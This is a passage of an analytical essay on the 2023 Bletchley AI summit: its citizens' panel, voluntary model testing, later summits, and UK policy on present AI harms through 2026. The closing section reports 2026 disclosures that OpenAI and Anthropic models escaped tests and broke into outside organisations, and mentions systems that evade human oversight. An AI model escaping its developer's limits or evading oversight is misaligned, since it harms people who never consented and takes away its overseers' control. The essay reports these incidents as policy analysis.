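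Some of these are vague, but the training fund and the recorder are specific enough for a minister to accept or reject. The panel argued that people who can be trusted with jury service can be trusted with decisions about AI. They also told the organisers they had wanted to hear more that week about harm from social media and the power of technologists, which were Crider's subjects, and about practical safeguards against AI as a weapon of mass destruction, which was closer to Sunak's.

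Eleven people are a very small sample, and a critic of the summit ran the panel, so the organiser's choice of experts and events may have influenced the results. The panel also had no power, and the organisation that ran it had no place at Bletchley. Antony Walker, deputy chief executive of techUK, which did have a place, came to hear the recommendations. He called the panel "incredibly important" and said that the debate had not heard enough from the people.

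The idea reappears in a later report, described in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, which recommends a permanent assembly of randomly chosen citizens. It cites a 2025 Ada Lovelace Institute survey in which 60% of British adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions on AI.

### What the companies gave up

The testing agreement is better evidence of the companies' influence than the guest list. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before release, when it had no serious competitor. It now had several, and each month of testing delayed sales by a month. Companies also lacked the secret knowledge of cyber and biological threats needed to test for them properly. They did make a concession by accepting a role for governments before release, since this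 could delay their products and subject them to examination by people with knowledge the companies lacked.

Clifford confirmed that the agreement was not binding and that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". He also clarified a point Sunak had left open, saying the government was not asking for model weights at this stage. He thought testers should get a model in the same form as the public would. They could test a chatbot by chatting to it, but would need the full model if the developer was going to release it openly. This approach is sensible for addressing misuse by customers, but less adequate for the risks of stolen weights or of a developer's internal use of a model before release.

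The agreement also suited developers in other ways. In it, the UK government recorded that responsibility for safety was "shared", including with the businesses and individuals who use the models. The participants did not settle what should happen if a model failed a test, so the company could still decide whether to release it. Kak welcomed the move towards independent testing but said the consensus would be "fragile" until lawmakers made it compulsory. She asked why developers would change a product in ways that hurt their profits.

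Later events soon supported her point about fragility. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, relayed a *Politico* report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared their models with the British institute before release, and that only Google DeepMind had. A year later, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the late safety report for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). They asked the company to publish evaluations on a fixed timetable and to name the outside testers.

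Cooperation has improved since. In July 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that the institute was getting recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, as eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports. Microsoft, Google and xAI, which all attended the Bletchley summit, have also agreed to testing by the British and American institutes, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. The voluntary approach has produced real access, but slowly, and the companies can still withdraw it.

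### Whether binding laws refute the charge of capture

Some governments have since stopped relying on promises. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and requires developers of the most capable ones to assess risks and report incidents. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. These laws suggest that the companies have not captured regulation everywhere.

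The EU and California laws are weaker evidence about Bletchley. The EU was already drafting its Act before Sunak announced the summit, and neither law came out of the summit's agreements. Companies could also still have shaped a binding law, because large firms can sometimes live with a costly rule more easily than their rivals can. That explanation is less likely for the California law, which puts its heaviest duties on the largest developers.

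Britain is the better test, and it still has no such law. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British protection. Among other things, Britain lacked statutory powers to access models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, and a power to stop a dangerous system. Less than three weeks later Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected mandatory testing. He warned that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

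That suits the companies, which have favoured voluntary testing while trying to keep strict rules away (Hersey, 2025, *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*). But it does not prove capture, since Reynolds's reason could be sincere and he could hold it without having been lobbied. It is perhaps better evidence for Kak's argument about concentration, because a government that depends on a few foreign suppliers may hesitate to regulate them even if they never lobby against regulation.

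### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Kak had hoped that the next summits would be in "a very different room". In Seoul, in May 2024, the leaders' session was open to a limited number of participants, according to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They were to report on how they were keeping their Bletchley commitments. Civil society groups welcomed the summit's new safety research but complained that narrow corporate interests dominated the field. They again asked for mandatory commitments and for workers and the public to be included, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review*.

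The French hosts changed much more in February 2025. Their summit had more than 1,000 participants and separate streams on subjects including the future of work, public services and global governance. The declaration included the aim of avoiding market concentration, which Crider had accused Sunak of leaving out. Britain and the United States refused to sign it. President Macron also launched Current AI, a foundation for AI in the public interest, whose core partners included Google and Salesforce. Most of the experts who spoke to Computer Weekly still considered concentration the defining problem of AI. Linda Griffin of Mozilla found people more willing to express their anger about it at the fringe events than in the main conference.

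The hosts of the New Delhi summit in February 2026 recorded 600,000 participants. This figure is hard to compare with Bletchley's 150 because New Delhi was the first of the summits that people could attend without an invitation. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports that civil society groups were still shut out of the main discussions on the day the chief executives of the major companies attended. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, criticised this on a panel that the organisers had put in a distant room in the last session of the last day. Okolo and Nelson had both signed the communique at Bletchley, so they were not neutral, but they had attended both summits.

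Nadesalingam makes a similar complaint on behalf of universities in *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?* He writes that about 150 academics went to New Delhi, compared with many hundreds of people from industry, and that Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, held a roundtable with chief executives but no equivalent for academics. By his figures, as many academics attended in New Delhi as there were participants of all kinds at Bletchley, but they still felt like spectators. Alanoca and Okolo want civil society to help design the agenda for the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

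## Whether frontier risk displaced present harms

The open letter's signatories objected to the summit's subject as well as its guests. Their complaint that frontier risk pushed present harms aside could mean that it filled the agenda at Bletchley, that it drew public attention away from those harms, or that ministers worked on it instead of them. The question about the agenda can largely be settled from the summit's own records, and researchers have run experiments on public attention. Government action is harder to judge because nobody knows what ministers would have done without a summit.

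### What the roundtables covered

The UK government published a short summary of each of the first day's eight roundtables, after discussing the points with their chairs.

| Roundtable | Present harms in the summary |
|---|---|
| 1. Misuse | None |
| 2. Unpredictable advances | None |
| 3. Loss of control | None |
| 4. AI in society | Threats to democracy, human rights, fairness and equality |
| 5. Developers | None |
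| 6. National policymakers | "Existing" risks in general; the digital divide |
| 7. International community | Global inequality |
| 8. Scientists | Risks of current models; concentration of power |

Only the fourth roundtable was mainly about present harms. Schaake, who later signed the critics' communique, chaired it. The roundtable's summary calls the social risks of known frontier models "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The participants wanted governments to clarify how existing rules on privacy and liability apply to AI. They also wanted tests that measure a model's effects on society where people use it, and a wide range of citizens on government advisory boards.

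None of the summaries mentions job losses, dismissal by algorithm, trade unions or the workers who label data. Bias was on the programme for discussion, but the word appears only once in the summaries, as a problem that AI might help to solve. Concentration of power, Crider's subject, gets one sentence, in which the scientists warned against repeating what had happened with the internet. The summaries are brief, so participants may have raised any of these subjects without the chair treating it as a main point.

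Frontier risk did therefore take up most of the agenda, as the organisers had intended, but it is less clear that it displaced anything. There is no sign that Sunak would otherwise have held a summit on present harms such as unfair dismissal, so the realistic alternative was a slightly broader version of the same meeting. That would have required little change, since giving one of the eight roundtables to work would have left seven for everything else.

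### Public attention

The best evidence on attention comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. One group read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in content but not in tone. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

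People who read headlines about existential risk mostly did not rate immediate harms lower than the control group did. Lower ratings would have suggested that existential risk distracts people from those harms. On a five-point scale, the headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the June rise was not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

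The exception was the May experiment, where people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed statistical significance after the same correction. The June experiment found no such drop, and it deserves more weight because it was larger and each person rated every statement instead of one from each category. However, all its participants were American, while half of those in May were British, so its evidence is stronger for the United States than for Britain, which held the summit.

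The study has other limits. The participants came from Prolific, a site that pays people to answer surveys, and the researchers balanced the samples only for ideology and gender. Participants read five headlines once, which is very different from seeing months of coverage. More importantly, a person can worry about two things at once, but newspapers have limited front-page space and ministers have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reads the result in much the same way, as evidence against the idea that individuals are simply distracted, which leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

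Warnings about extinction may not distract people much from present harms. Participants in the June experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than extinction, and more likely to do so. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose when the subject was closer to people's own lives, such as jobs, relationships or mental health. They add that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure.

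A more elaborate version of the complaint is that talk of existential risk creates hype and investment, which draw attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and the investment may have caused the worry about existential risk rather than resulted from it. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from present harms, but they could do so without mentioning extinction.

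### The Digital Markets Act

Crider's specific test of Sunak's priorities was whether he would get the Digital Markets Bill through Parliament intact. He got it through in May 2024, less than seven months after her statement and just before a general election, but not quite intact. In November 2023 ministers had amended it to let companies contest a fine on its merits, instead of only arguing that the regulator had acted unlawfully. The regulator can still fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, which partly meets Crider's complaint that the platforms could ignore fines.

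Under the Act, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) first decides whether a company has "strategic market status", meaning substantial and entrenched power in a particular digital activity. It can then set rules of conduct for that activity. These powers took effect in January 2025, according to the CMA's *Improving the way Apple and Google deliver app store services* (2026), and that October the authority designated Google for search, and both Apple and Google for their mobile platforms. The authority moved slowly, and the law firm Macfarlanes, in *The CMA’s SMS investigations into Apple and Google*, wrote of "considerable delay".

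The CMA began gently, seeking voluntary commitments on app stores from Apple and Google in February 2026 instead of imposing requirements. In June it imposed three requirements on Google's search business, and companies affected by a breach can enforce them in law. According to Steptoe's *The Tiger Awakes*, they protect publishers whose work appears in AI-generated answers, require fair ranking of businesses and let users move their data. The CMA's *Promoting competition and innovation in digital markets* records a proposed decision, published in October, on whether to designate Microsoft for its business software.

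The same government that held the summit passed this Act, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the summit crowded out competition law. The summit did not prompt the Act either, since ministers had introduced the bill before Sunak announced the meeting. The Act has so far done little about the harm Crider described. The CMA has not designated Meta, and none of the three requirements on Google concerns what teenagers see on a screen. The government responded more directly in 2026, when it announced a ban on social media for under-16s. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, took credit for the ban in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026).

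### Algorithms at work

Before the summit, Article 22 of the UK's data protection law gave British workers some protection from algorithms. It prohibited fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, with narrow exceptions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 from 5 February 2026, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Employers may now generally let software make such decisions if there are safeguards. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, calls this a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

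The change puts more of the burden on the person affected, who may not know that software made the decision. Employers may not know either. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were probably relying on decisions without meaningful human involvement. In March 2026 the ICO told businesses to review their systems.

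Neither version of the law does much about software that only advises. The visa tool would probably have fallen outside both, because a caseworker made the final decision. Equality, employment and health and safety law still apply to such systems, but a worker has to find out enough about a system to use those laws.

In July 2026, nearly three years after the open letter, the government began consulting on how to regulate workplace monitoring, including algorithmic management. According to BDBF's *Government launches consultation on regulating workplace monitoring technologies*, the options ranged from guidance or a statutory code to a legal duty to consult workers before introducing some technologies, with payments to workers if the employer failed to do so. Littler's *UK government consults on workplace monitoring technologies* calls the consultation the first significant step towards Labour's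 promises on workplace surveillance and discriminatory algorithms. In its response, the Communication Workers Union (CWU, 2026) said that monitoring technology damaged its members' physical and mental health and increased sickness absence.

This is the best evidence for the critics' view that present harms got too little attention, but it is weak evidence that frontier risk was the reason. The government relaxed the data law to make innovation easier, and Sunak's ministers had proposed much the same change in a bill that predated the summit. The consultation came from the business department, which had not organised the summit. The pursuit of economic growth is more likely than the fear of extinction to have displaced workers' protection, if anything did.

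### From AI safety to AI security

The clearest case of a government dropping work on present harms is the AI Safety Institute, which Sunak launched at Bletchley and whose original remit included bias and misinformation. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by Donelan's department, DSIT, made societal impacts one of four priorities for early testing, alongside dangerous uses, system security and loss of control. Testers were to look at biased outputs, discrimination, privacy and effects on democracy. The institute was never meant to be a regulator, so it could not have punished any discrimination it measured.

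In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would have a new team on criminal misuse.

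Kyle also insisted that the institute's work "won't change". Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities its staff had "always focussed on". This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 plan. It could still be true of how staff spent their time, since they may have done little work on a published priority, but Kyle gave no figures for work on bias before or after the change. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly removed bias from the institute's focus, and he thought it unclear whether ministers still had a plan to address it.

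Kyle (2025) replied, in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, that his department dealt with bias elsewhere. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on ways to reduce discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, which means checking AI systems before and during use. These could be useful, but neither clearly replaces a public body that itself tests the leading models for discrimination. In July 2026 the government announced that it would scrap Kyle's old department and move AI policy to the Cabinet Office, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026), so others are now responsible for keeping his commitment on bias.

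The summit deserves some credit for the institute, but not much blame for its later change in priorities. A different government made that change fifteen months after the summit, citing national security and crime. Several of the new priorities were also present harms, such as criminals' use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute mainly lost work on discrimination, and existential risk was not the only priority that displaced it.

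### The case for the frontier focus

An international summit is best used for problems that countries can't solve alone. The seventh roundtable made this argument about frontier AI, which a company can develop in one country and release in another within days. Even if Britain had strict rules on dangerous models, people there would still be exposed if another country had none. But an employer in Leeds who uses an algorithm to dismiss someone is subject to British law, which Parliament can change without another country's agreement. On this view, the organisers left present harms to other bodies because those bodies were better placed to deal with them.

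Frontier risks may also be harder to undo. Participants in the second roundtable pointed out that nobody can withdraw an openly released model once others have copied it. Dropping the visa algorithm stopped the harm from growing, though it did not compensate everyone already harmed. A government could not contain a dangerous model in the same way once it was on thousands of private computers.

A *Nature* editorial had urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Critics therefore have to show that extinction is improbable enough to ignore, or that preparing for it does no good.

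I find no weakness in the principle itself, but it doesn't say how much of a meeting the disaster should get.

 

The division of labour between countries and summits is also less clear than the organisers suggested. Present harms that cross borders, like those to the Nairobi moderators, could benefit from international cooperation too. Leaving a problem to national regulators helps only if they have the powers to deal with it, which is doubtful for algorithms used in the workplace.

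Some sceptics who came to Bletchley, such as Kak, still saw value in its main project, independent testing. Ten other countries have since set up similar institutes, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, which is a practical benefit whether or not AI poses a risk of extinction.

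### The incidents of 2026

The open letter dismissed the summit's subject as speculation, which was not unreasonable in 2023. Even the roundtable on loss of control concluded that current models posed no existential risk and were "relatively easily controlled". They needed human prompting, generally failed at planning towards a goal, and could do little in the real world. But the participants expected future models to be more capable in each of these respects.

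They were right. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had escaped tests and broken into outside organisations, three in Anthropic's case, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). These incidents were far from human extinction and do not show that it is likely. But loss of control was a present harm for those organisations, and the incidents show that a model can escape its developer's limits and harm people who never agreed to take part in the test.

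The British government now treats frontier risk as a practical problem. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced work on responding to serious incidents involving AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with little supervision. Ministers would also explore using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities from systems that evade human oversight, and look at how to identify and report near misses. Reporting matters because the public learned of the July incidents from the companies whose models had caused them.
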